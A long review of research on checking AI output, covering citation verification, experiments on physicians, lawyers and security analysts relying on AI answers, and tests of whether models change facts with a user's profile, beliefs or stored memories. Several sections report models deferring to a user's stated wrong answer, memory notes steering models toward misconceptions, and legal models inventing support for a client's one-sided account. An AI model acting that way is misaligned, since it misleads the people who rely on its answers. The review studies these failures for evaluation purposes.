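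The report may also match a behaviour to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The system searches the catalogue only after it has found the behaviour in the code, and the second agent rejects any match that doesn't have both a catalogue entry and evidence in the code. This prevents the description of a known attack from being treated as proof that the app carries it out.

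In tests against descriptions that analysts had confirmed, Malaika wrote better reports than earlier systems based on language models. It was cheaper than general coding agents and made fewer unsupported claims, though those agents are built to search more widely. Removing each of the main forms of checking led to different kinds of mistakes. The separate test of the catalogue matches covered only 20 apps.

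Malaika reads an app's code without running it, so its evidence is locations in the code, not logs from a victim's phone. The agent that checks this evidence is also a language model, and it could misread the same code that the first agent misread.

### Why a valid citation is not enough

Several true statements can lead to a conclusion that none of their sources supports. One trial may show that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another study may show that people with high blood pressure have more strokes. An AI could cite both correctly and conclude that the drug prevents strokes. But the drug might have a side effect that causes strokes, and only a study that counts strokes among people who take it can show whether it prevents them. A checker that tests each cited sentence separately won't detect the unsupported inference.

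Selective evidence can mislead even when an answer makes just one claim. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 20 teams each run a trial with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that at least one trial shows a benefit is 64%. A system that finds only such a trial can quote it accurately and score perfectly on citation precision and recall. To expose the problem, the system also has to search for evidence against its answer and show what it found.

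The reader should also be able to repeat the search. Ahmed and colleagues note that systems with live search may retrieve different evidence each time, so two doctors who ask the same question may not see the same papers. Storing a copy of the retrieved passages, including those not used in the answer, would give both doctors the same material to discuss.

Hicks notes that AI mistakes in law include arguments that subtly hurt the client, as well as fake cases. For example, a tenant's brief might accurately cite a real judgment to reduce the damages for a broken lease, and so concede that the tenant broke it. The citation would pass every check in this section, but a lawyer who knew the facts might have argued that the tenant never broke the lease.

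## Controlled experiments on checking AI output

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They add that most decision tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If they are right, a source link helps a doctor or lawyer only when the linked text can settle the question and reading it takes less work than finding the answer unaided.

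### Mazes and prognoses

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Anyone can follow the line to see within seconds whether it crosses a wall, although finding a path from scratch might take minutes. This check can confirm that a way through exists but can't rule one out, because the maze may have another path even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

Suppose an AI estimates that a cancer patient has a 30% chance of living another five years and lists the patient's age and tumour size as its main reasons. The oncologist can confirm both facts, but they don't show whether the patient will live that long. Even if the patient does, that wouldn't show that the 30% estimate was wrong.

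Highlighting the text that supports an AI's answer can be enough to check some answers but not others. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words "engaging" and "wowed", the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

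Fok and Weld use the term "complementary performance" for cases where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. This can happen even with a poor AI. For example, a person might classify 80% of images correctly and an AI only 10%. If the person can recognise each correct AI answer and otherwise relies on their own judgment, together they classify 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% of images correctly.

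Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This didn't happen in 21 of the other 24. It did happen in the remaining three, but people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both. The pattern fits the theory closely, although Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

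Experiments with mazes and similar puzzles provide more direct support. They measured overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

### Physicians who judged the citations

Answers to medical questions are often harder to check than a maze solution but easier than a prognosis, because a textbook passage may settle the question or may cover the right disease without answering it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what 46 physicians from 21 countries did with such passages. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, for a total of 736 decisions.

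For every question, the physician first chose an answer without help. The physician then saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original choice.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

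The next table covers the decisions in which only the AI or only the physician was right at first. A citation counts as supportive if the physician judged it to be.

| Starting point | What the physician did | At least one supportive citation | No supportive citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong | Adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right | Kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

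When a citation seemed to support a wrong AI answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. When no citation seemed to support it, they did so in 2 of 25. (The other six harmful changes happened when the physician and the AI had both been right.)

These are small numbers. If two more of the 23 decisions had gone the other way, the figure would have been 43.5% instead of 34.8%. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53%, compared with 79% to 100% for decisions without a supportive citation, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

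The study shows an association between perceived support and changing an answer, but it does not show that the citations caused the change, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already doubted their first choice may have been quicker both to see support in a passage and to switch. Some wrong answers may also have been plausible enough to persuade physicians without any citation.

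Part of the overall improvement may also come from thinking about the question a second time, since every physician answered without help first. No group saw the AI's answer without citations or received the textbook without the AI. To separate these effects, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that contradict them, passages that merely share their topic, or no passages.

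The score also depends on the answer key. If a question's official answer is out of date, a physician who switches because of a newer guideline counts as misled. The main finding is based on 15 decisions, so even a few such questions would matter.

The physicians had good reason to treat a supportive citation as a sign that the AI was right. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions. When most of them found at least one citation supportive, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Among the 144 decisions in the table where a citation was supportive, the AI was right in 121, or 84%.

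Whether the 15 changes were mistakes therefore depends on how we judge reliance. Chanda and colleagues judge it by outcome, so accepting a wrong answer is always a failure. Fok and Weld prefer to judge it by whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. They give the example of two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, judging by outcome makes trusting the AI right for one application and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

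By Fok and Weld's standard, many of the 15 changes were reasonable bets that lost. The physicians' first answers and their later choices also show how much better checking could gain:

| | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with the AI | 608 | 82.6% |
| The AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Someone who could always tell which of the two was right | 692 | 94.0% |

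The physicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but they would have scored higher still by copying all its answers. This shows that the citations did not enable them to pick out the AI's errors reliably. Copying would still not be a sensible policy in a clinic, where physicians have no list of five options or answer key.

### Full text, passages or an AI's explanation

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to different kinds of evidence. This allows firmer conclusions about cause, but most of the experiments tested members of the public. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the United States through an online platform. Participants read 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong.

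One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. A third saw an AI's explanation of the answer and couldn't open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
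| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but people with the AI explanation were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. Assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, we can estimate from the table that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the explanation. The explanation group's overall accuracy stayed close to the others' because it accepted about 98% of the correct answers, compared with 91% for the article group and 84% for the paragraph group.

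A more reliable AI would make this problem harder to see. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would score about 95% overall and the article group about 90%, even though the explanation group would still miss more than half of the errors.

The experiment may overstate the danger of AI explanations in general. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It still flagged some wrong answers. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more. The result applies best to the common case in which a system justifies its own output.

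For short facts such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal, the article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also somewhat more accurate than the paragraph group, but that difference could be due to chance. Similarly, a lawyer may need only the relevant clause to check a date in a contract, but probably needs the whole document to check a summary of the parties' duties.

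### Evidence one click away

In Irons's experiment, people who got an AI explanation had no way to check what it was based on. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 of their online participants two source documents that opened with one click. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never produces as much energy as its construction uses, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

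One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw no explanation. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. If using a correct verdict and refusing a wrong one count as good decisions, participants decided well 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This measure is harsh, because someone who does more research on a correct verdict loses only time. Sessions averaged about 30 minutes, including the questionnaire.

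The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents made people more critical. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how participants would have done without them.

The experiment shows that people will read evidence if it is close at hand. In the control group, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with about 56% in the groups with explanations, so explanations seem to replace some of the reading. People who trusted the AI less said they used the documents more, perhaps because distrust made them check, or because checking turned up mistakes that lowered their trust.

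People open links to outside pages much less often. Warren and colleagues report that participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Even so, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both, unless they contained visible inconsistencies.

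The sources in that experiment seem to have protected people from wrong answers, while Chanda's physicians often followed wrong answers that came with apparent support. This is probably because the 2025 researchers chose sources with correct information, so anyone who opened a link beside a wrong answer could find the right one. Chanda's system selected its passages automatically, and about 39% of the passages physicians rated did not support the answer beside them. Even a passage about the right disease may leave out the fact that would expose the error.

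In both Irons's and Warren's experiments, everyone in a group saw the same evidence for a given claim, so neither tested what happens when the evidence differs from user to user.

### Security analysts

Experiments with working security analysts are scarce. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes research on how confidence displays affect their decisions as scant. (SOC stands for security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems.)

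*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested 12 analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms, with an AI recommendation for each alert. Every participant saw four alerts with each style of explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0 to 100) |
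|---|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

One explanation of what would have changed the answer is that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's internet address had not been on a list of known threats. This describes the AI's reasoning and can't by itself verify that an attack took place, but it points to the entry on the threat list, which an analyst can look up. Students tended to accept the written reasoning too readily.

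Each accuracy figure is based on only 96 decisions, and Rajhans describes her design advice as preliminary. She works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. No group worked without the AI, and the results don't include the AI's own accuracy, so we can't tell whether the 82% accuracy came from people catching its errors or agreeing with it more often. The paper calls the changes of mind "justified", although its definition counts any change after reading an explanation, including a change for the worse.

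Field studies show how analysts might use such tools at work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that gathered evidence about alerts from several systems and drafted a report, while the analyst made the decision. Experienced analysts could use it during the last four months of the project. They chose when to use it and might have used it mainly for routine cases, so comparing alerts handled with and without it would not show its effect.

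### Lawyers

There seems to be no controlled experiment on whether practising lawyers catch more AI mistakes with one kind of evidence display than with another. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews studies of made-up content in general models, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and automatic citation checking. It concludes that a lawyer can't judge from a handful of such studies how far to trust a tool on a particular case.

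In the closest experiment, from 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a reasoning model, with a legal tool that retrieves sources, or without AI. They graded the finished work, which is useful for deciding whether to buy a tool, but they did not plant errors to see who would notice them.

Surveys are a weak substitute for controlled experiments. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. But people may overstate how carefully they check, and students who already check carefully are more likely to discover an invented citation.

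In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give lawyers a brief with known errors, randomly assign them to see links, quoted passages or full judgments, and record which errors they find and how long they take. Citation errors would be a good place to start because the judgment settles whether a quotation is accurate.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One cognitive forcing function asks people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. Others delay the AI's answer or make the user say why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these techniques to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt habitual thinking.

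In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Their participants were online workers making choices about food, and they liked the more effective versions less. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence risk, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

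The physicians in Chanda's study all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have abandoned more if they had seen the AI's answer first. It does show that experts can commit to a correct answer and still switch to a wrong one that appears to be supported.

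The extra step also takes time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI for pathology, the AI led people in about 7% of cases into errors they were unlikely to have made alone. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but people's performance fell further than the shortage of time alone would explain. Busy staff may therefore need the extra step most and have the least time for it. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn in *ContextBuddy* that forcing methods may also make people rely too little on the AI, particularly experienced analysts who distrust it.

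A milder version shows the evidence before the AI's answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built such a system for food scientists and watched six people with experience in the field use it. The participants inspected the evidence first and traced some discrepancies back to the database. But if the retrieved evidence left out a fact the user didn't know, nothing on the screen could reveal the gap. With six users and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the system reduces mistakes.

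### Evidence for and against each option

A system can list the plausible answers with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one and defending it. Researchers call this evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion that could be melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). The doctor sees which features fit each diagnosis and which do not, then decides.

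Fok and Weld use a maze to show why this might work. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. If the AI draws a path to only one exit, the reader still has to find the other two paths. If it draws the shortest path to each exit, the reader can compare them. Fok and Weld predicted this but did not test it.

Singh and colleagues tested a display of this kind in an experiment where 13 people who were not security analysts classified network intrusions. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 21.1% and they needed 24% less time. The assistant had also learnt which data to show for each alert, so the improvement may come from that selection rather than from seeing both sides.

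Studies with experts have so far mostly collected opinions. In *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), five psychologists rated the usefulness of seeing contradictory evidence at 4.9 out of 5. They didn't have to act on the recommendations they were rating, and people can like a display that doesn't improve their decisions.

Physicians were less enthusiastic in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). The AI showed them one recommended treatment, several options to consider, or options to avoid. Some of those who saw several options found them confusing, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Among those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather see what to do. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had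 seen a single recommendation. Only 158 participants left comments, and few raised any one of these points, so the comments can't establish which display leads to better treatment.

The discomfort may sometimes be appropriate. When two sepsis treatments are about equally good, a display that makes one look clearly better is misleading. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians who saw no meaningful difference between the predicted results of two plans sometimes concluded that neither was obviously better. Information about colleagues' choices had more influence. For one patient, many clinicians were torn between giving fluids and giving a drug that raises blood pressure, but everyone who learnt that most of their colleagues had not given the drug chose fluids. What colleagues usually do is relevant, but it doesn't verify that fluids were right for this patient.

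### Marking unsupported claims

A third remedy leaves the answer in place and flags the statements that a checker can't match to a source, so readers can focus on those. Unlike displaying every option, this adds little reading, but it depends on the checker's accuracy.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI finds citation errors they had inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best result they highlight, from GPT-5 with search tools, has a recall (sensitivity) of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. The checker therefore found about 84 of every 100 errors. If both figures describe the same set of flags, its precision was about 41%, or roughly 122 false alarms for every 84 errors found.

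If most citations carried no flag, looking up every flagged one would still take a lawyer less time than checking the whole brief. But after a long run of false alarms, the lawyer might start to ignore the flags. The 16 unflagged errors are also a danger because a reader may assume that someone has checked any citation without a flag. Liu and colleagues tested the checker without lawyers, so how lawyers would respond is unknown.

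*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, clinicians who saw every AI prediction, and clinicians who saw every prediction except some potentially harmful ones that the system withheld. Withholding those predictions reduced the overall harm from following bad advice, but it led to more false negatives (missed conditions). Perhaps some clinicians took the AI's silence to mean that nothing was wrong. A visible label such as "no supporting source found" might avoid this, but the experiment did not test one.

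The three remedies would have had different effects on the 15 correct answers that Chanda's physicians gave up. Asking the physicians to decide before seeing the AI's answer would have changed nothing, because they had already done so. A display of every option could have shown them a passage supporting their original choice. Flags would have helped only if the checker could tell a passage that proves an answer from one that merely discusses the same disease, which the physicians themselves often failed to do. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that make this distinction visible and require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

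## Tests of whether answers change with the user

A lawyer who checks an AI's answer against its source can't tell from that whether the other side asked the same question and got a different answer or different evidence. Researchers test for such differences by asking the same question many times and changing only what the AI knows about the user.

### The paired test

In a paired test, a researcher asks a model the same question twice, changing one detail about the user, and compares the facts in the two answers. This detail may be a profile ("retired nurse, 68"), a history of earlier chats or a stated belief ("I'm sure this is benign"). The model version and the documents it can search stay the same.

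Language models often vary their answers even when nothing about the user changes, so the researcher also has to repeat each question with the same profile. Suppose the answers differ for 12 of 100 questions between two profiles, and for 8 when the researcher repeats the questions with the same profile. Then only about 4 of the 12 differences are due to the profile.

Comparing accuracy scores isn't enough, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in the study of breast-cancer slides.

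*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) is a good example of the design. The researchers asked models to choose a physician for patients who were new in town, had a chronic condition or had no insurance. Every model received the same 3,024 sets of physicians, fixed in advance. The researchers repeated some trials with no patient profile and ran others five times unchanged.

The way users write also reveals something about them. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold clinical cases in patients' own words and found that this made models less accurate. Rewriting can accidentally change a symptom or a date, so the researchers had to check that each retelling preserved the facts.

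### Different profiles, different facts

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as border security and vaccine safety. They repeated each request with the profiles of 100 invented Americans, which included age, sex and occupation. They converted the answers into embeddings and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok-4.

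A low score doesn't prove that the profiles mattered, because a model's answers may vary even when the profile stays the same. As a control, Banyas and colleagues gave each model a single profile and asked 100 times about the health effects of genetically modified food. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than repeated answers to one person. When the researchers instead compared the organisations and other named things in the answers, this was true of only 14 models, close to the half expected by chance. The control covered one topic and one profile, so it is a rough baseline for the other 14 topics.

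Two answers can have similar embeddings but state different facts. A sentence that recommends 5 mg of a drug may have almost the same embedding as one that recommends 50 mg. The test also doesn't check whether the facts are true.

### Wording, evidence and conclusion

A system can tailor three parts of an answer, and a test needs a different comparison for each:

| What changes | Example | What to compare |
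|---|---|---|
| Wording | A patient reads "worn cartilage" and a doctor reads "joint space narrowing" | Reading level and tone |
| Selection of evidence | A landlord and a tenant see different clauses of one lease | Facts and sources in each answer |
| Conclusion | One user hears that a growth is benign and another that it needs a biopsy | Final answers |

Banyas and colleagues found examples of the first two. When they asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers, with comparisons such as showing a library card. Qwen3-Max began with facts about enforcement for some users and facts about geography for others. Users who got the enforcement facts first averaged 39 years old, compared with 21 for the others, and a smaller share of them were women. Both sets of facts could be true and still give people different impressions.

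Wording can also affect a decision. If a doctor reads "urgent" and a patient reads "worth a look at some point", the patient may wait too long, even if both screens show the same grade and scan.

### Stated beliefs

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, March 2026) tested nine models and separated the effect of a user's stated belief from that of the user's profile. In the legal test, the models answered 500 multiple-choice law questions. The researchers then repeated the questions, adding that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. In a third version, they also added a random user profile with details such as age, education and personality.

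The user's stated belief lowered accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points, ranging from 3 to 29 across the models. Adding the profile brought the average drop to 16 points. Seven of the nine models repeated the user's mistake about equally often with and without a profile. Mistral Small 3.2 repeated it less often with a profile (57.2%) than without one (67.8%).

The profile therefore added little to the effect of the stated belief. Kelley and Riedl did not test these questions with a profile alone, so a profile might still change some answers when the user states no belief. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not explain why the user was wrong.

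The drop may not be specific to users' beliefs. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) added misleading authorities to the text models received, without changing who was asking. As the researchers added more, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on a legal test and from 65.2% to 50.5% on a medical one. A researcher could test whether a model is deferring to the user by attributing the same wrong answer to the user in one version and to a stranger in the other.

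Profiles had clearer effects on questions without an answer key. In debates, an AI judge compared replies written with and without a profile. It rated the personalised reply as more open to the user's view in 70.4% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect. In a check on one model, replacing the profile with a text about Washington DC removed the effect. However, the judge was instructed to count words such as "might" and "perhaps" as openness, so the result may reflect wording more than a change of position.

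Kelley and Riedl measured changes of position separately, in ten-round debates with one model. Giving the model a user profile did not by itself make it abandon its position significantly more often. The model did so more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experiences, but that condition changed the arguments as well as the user. When asked for personal advice, most models challenged the user's assumptions more often if they had a profile, so personal information doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

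### Stored histories

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether this memory causes factual errors. Its benchmark pairs the chat histories of 500 users with 500 questions that need the history and 500 that don't. The researchers used half of each set for testing and tried four ways of adding the history to three small or medium-sized models.

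The models answered between 9% and 40% of the factual questions correctly with the history included. The researchers built a tool that detects when personal context is likely to interfere with a factual question and removes that context's effect inside the model. The strictest version raised scores on the factual questions to between 58% and 86%, but lowered scores on the questions that needed the history by 1 to 10 points.

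These figures come from a deliberately difficult test. Sun and colleagues picked factual questions that resembled each user's old chats but could not be answered from them. Their prompts also told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, so some errors may have come from following that instruction. An ordinary user who asks an unrelated question would probably see a much smaller effect.

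The researchers also had larger models teach students, using small models rather than people as the students. Students with a personalised teacher gave fewer correct final answers, with an average drop of 10.5%. But the researchers instructed the ordinary teacher to explain each step in detail and the personalised teacher to answer concisely from the chat history, and this difference could explain part of the drop.

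Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from old chats and give them to the model later. In the invented chats, a user expressed a plausible misconception. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one that fitted the misconception:

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
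|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row is above zero presumably because the model's answers vary between runs. The effect on science and medicine is only about two percentage points, though that could still matter to a service that answers a million medical questions. The notes had a much larger effect on the moral questions, which came from a collection that excluded controversial cases.

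Bensal and colleagues traced much of the problem to the notes, which often kept what the user had said and dropped the assistant's correction. When the user had accepted the correction in the chat, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user's recorded belief was right, it led the model to correct 38% to 43% of the science and medical answers it had first got wrong.

### Patients, doctors and lawyers

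Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, took 5,107 questions about recovery from opioid addiction and rewrote each one as a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner might ask it. The rewritten questions suggested the role without having to state it. Five models answered them, and a program scored how much guidance and emotional support each answer contained. The table gives the average change from a neutral version of the question:

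| Person asking | Guidance | Emotional support | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | – | – | 8% |
| Patient | −15% | +15% | 15% |
| Caregiver | −23% | +19% | 9% |
| Practitioner | No significant change | −9% | 5% |

Patients may need reassurance more than practitioners do, but they also need to know which withdrawal symptoms are dangerous. An answer that replaces this information with sympathy differs in content as well as tone. Kaur and colleagues measured the amount of guidance, not its accuracy, so a shorter answer could have kept the most important facts. The rewritten questions also included personal details, such as being on the third day of withdrawal, some of which should change the advice.

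*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested two models by having them summarise 200 Swiss judgments for a judge, a prosecutor and lawyers on each side. Summaries for lawyers were more selective about the facts than neutral ones. In a preliminary test, an AI evaluator rated bias from 0 to 10 by looking for points that an expert's summary included and the model's left out. Summaries for judges scored about 6.5, and those for defence lawyers and lawyers in private disputes scored about half a point higher.

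The difference is small, and at least part of it comes from the instructions, which asked for arguments that supported the lawyer's client. A lawyer who requests such a summary knows that it is one-sided. Cho and colleagues are more concerned about systems that infer the user's role from earlier chats and select facts without being asked. Their experiment shows what the resulting summary might look like but doesn't test such a system.

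*DLawBench* (2026) simulates consultations in which a client tells one side of a story, then compares the advice with the court record of the dispute. Some models accepted the client's account without testing it, and some invented support for it. Without the court record, an evaluator might have rated the same advice as attentive and helpful.

No comparable test seems to exist for security questions. Researchers could give a model one server log and ask how serious the incident is, first posing as a trainee and then as the head of security. They could also add "I think this is a false alarm" to one version of the prompt.

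### Personalised messages that improved accuracy

Tailoring can also help people accept facts they would otherwise reject. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated how far they believed political statements around the 2024 American presidential election. They could then change their ratings after reading either three responses from other participants, or two responses and a message from an AI bot.

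The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true. It then chose news articles from sources it predicted the person would prefer and adapted its style to that person. People who saw the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the other group. These figures come from the paper's text, but one of its tables swaps the group labels. About 70% of the people with a bot chose to follow it at least once.

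The experiment had no bot that gave everyone the same message, so the improvement may have come from accurate information alone. The bot also did not have to work out what was true. The result suggests that a system can tailor wording and sources without leading people to false conclusions, as long as it is given the right answer first. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot with bad information could spread it just as effectively.

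The tailored sources may also lead two people to the same correct conclusion through different newspapers, leaving them unable to check each other's reasons. Belief ratings don't measure this problem. A link to the underlying statistics in both messages would solve it.

### Which differences are legitimate

Some answers should depend on the user's situation. A child needs a smaller dose than an adult, a tenant in Scotland has different rights from one in England, and the same software flaw may be urgent on a hospital's network but harmless on a machine not connected to it. These facts about the case matter regardless of who asks.

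A useful test is to change the person asking and keep the case the same. If a nurse asks about a patient's dose, the calculation should use the patient's age, not the nurse's. Neither a chief executive's rank nor their belief that an alert is a false alarm should lower the alert's severity. But if the chief executive reports that the company was running a planned test at the time, that is evidence about the incident, and the analysts should check it and add it to the record.

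*PersistBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction for stored memories. It counts an answer as faulty if it should be neutral and factual but is influenced by the user's beliefs or identity. Deleting all memories could remove information that may still be important, such as an allergy a patient mentioned last month. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a system uses a memory, limits its influence, updates it or ignores it as appropriate.

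### One severity grade for three people

Suppose a doctor, a patient and an insurer ask an AI system about the same arthritic knee. The answer to each should contain these fields in identical form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Grade 3 arthritis in the right knee |
| Scale and version | Kellgren–Lawrence, with the definitions the readers used |
| Measurement | Narrowest gap between the bones: 2.4 mm |
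| Sources | The X-ray from 3 March and the readers' notes |
| Uncertainty | Two readers chose grade 3 and one chose grade 2 |

Other parts of the answer can vary:

| Person | Wording | Added material | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Technical terms | Treatment guideline | Would surgery help? |
| Patient | Plain language and a diagram | Exercises and warning signs | What will reduce the pain? |
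| Insurer | Short summary | Clause of the policy | Does the policy cover surgery? |

If the policy covers surgery only from grade 3, the disagreement between the readers could decide the claim. A system that showed the disagreement to the insurer but hid it from the patient would leave the patient unable to understand a refusal. The insurer decides whether to pay under a separate rule, so that decision shouldn't change the grade shown to any user.

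The patient may hope the arthritis is mild, and the system can respond kindly without changing the grade from 3 to 2. But if the patient notices that the X-ray shows the left knee, the hospital should correct the record for all three people. If privacy rules prevent the insurer from seeing the full notes, the system should mark the field as withheld rather than fill it with something else.

### Designs that keep the evidence shared

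A case record with a permanent address lets people confirm that they are discussing the same thing. Existing products include parts of this design. A published software flaw usually has a CVE number that leads every analyst to the same entry, and hospital systems give each medical image its own identifier. Entries can change, so the address should also specify a version. Linking every user's AI answer to one such record is mostly a proposal, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether it improves decisions.

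A notice can show users what personal context shaped an answer. When Google introduced a personalised version of Gemini in March 2025, it said the app would show whether an answer drew on saved information, earlier chats or search history. Few public tests seem to have examined whether such notices are complete or help people notice a distorted answer. A list of stored memories would also omit cues in the question itself, such as the phrasing that distinguished patients from practitioners in the test by Kaur and colleagues.

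Products also let people remove personal context. ChatGPT users, for example, can delete saved memories or start a temporary chat that doesn't use them. Sun and colleagues' tool is a research prototype that does this automatically for factual questions. They tested it only on their own benchmark, and it needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an outside company can't add it to a closed model. A simpler design would show the answers with and without personal context side by side, so users could see whether their history changed the wording, evidence or conclusion.

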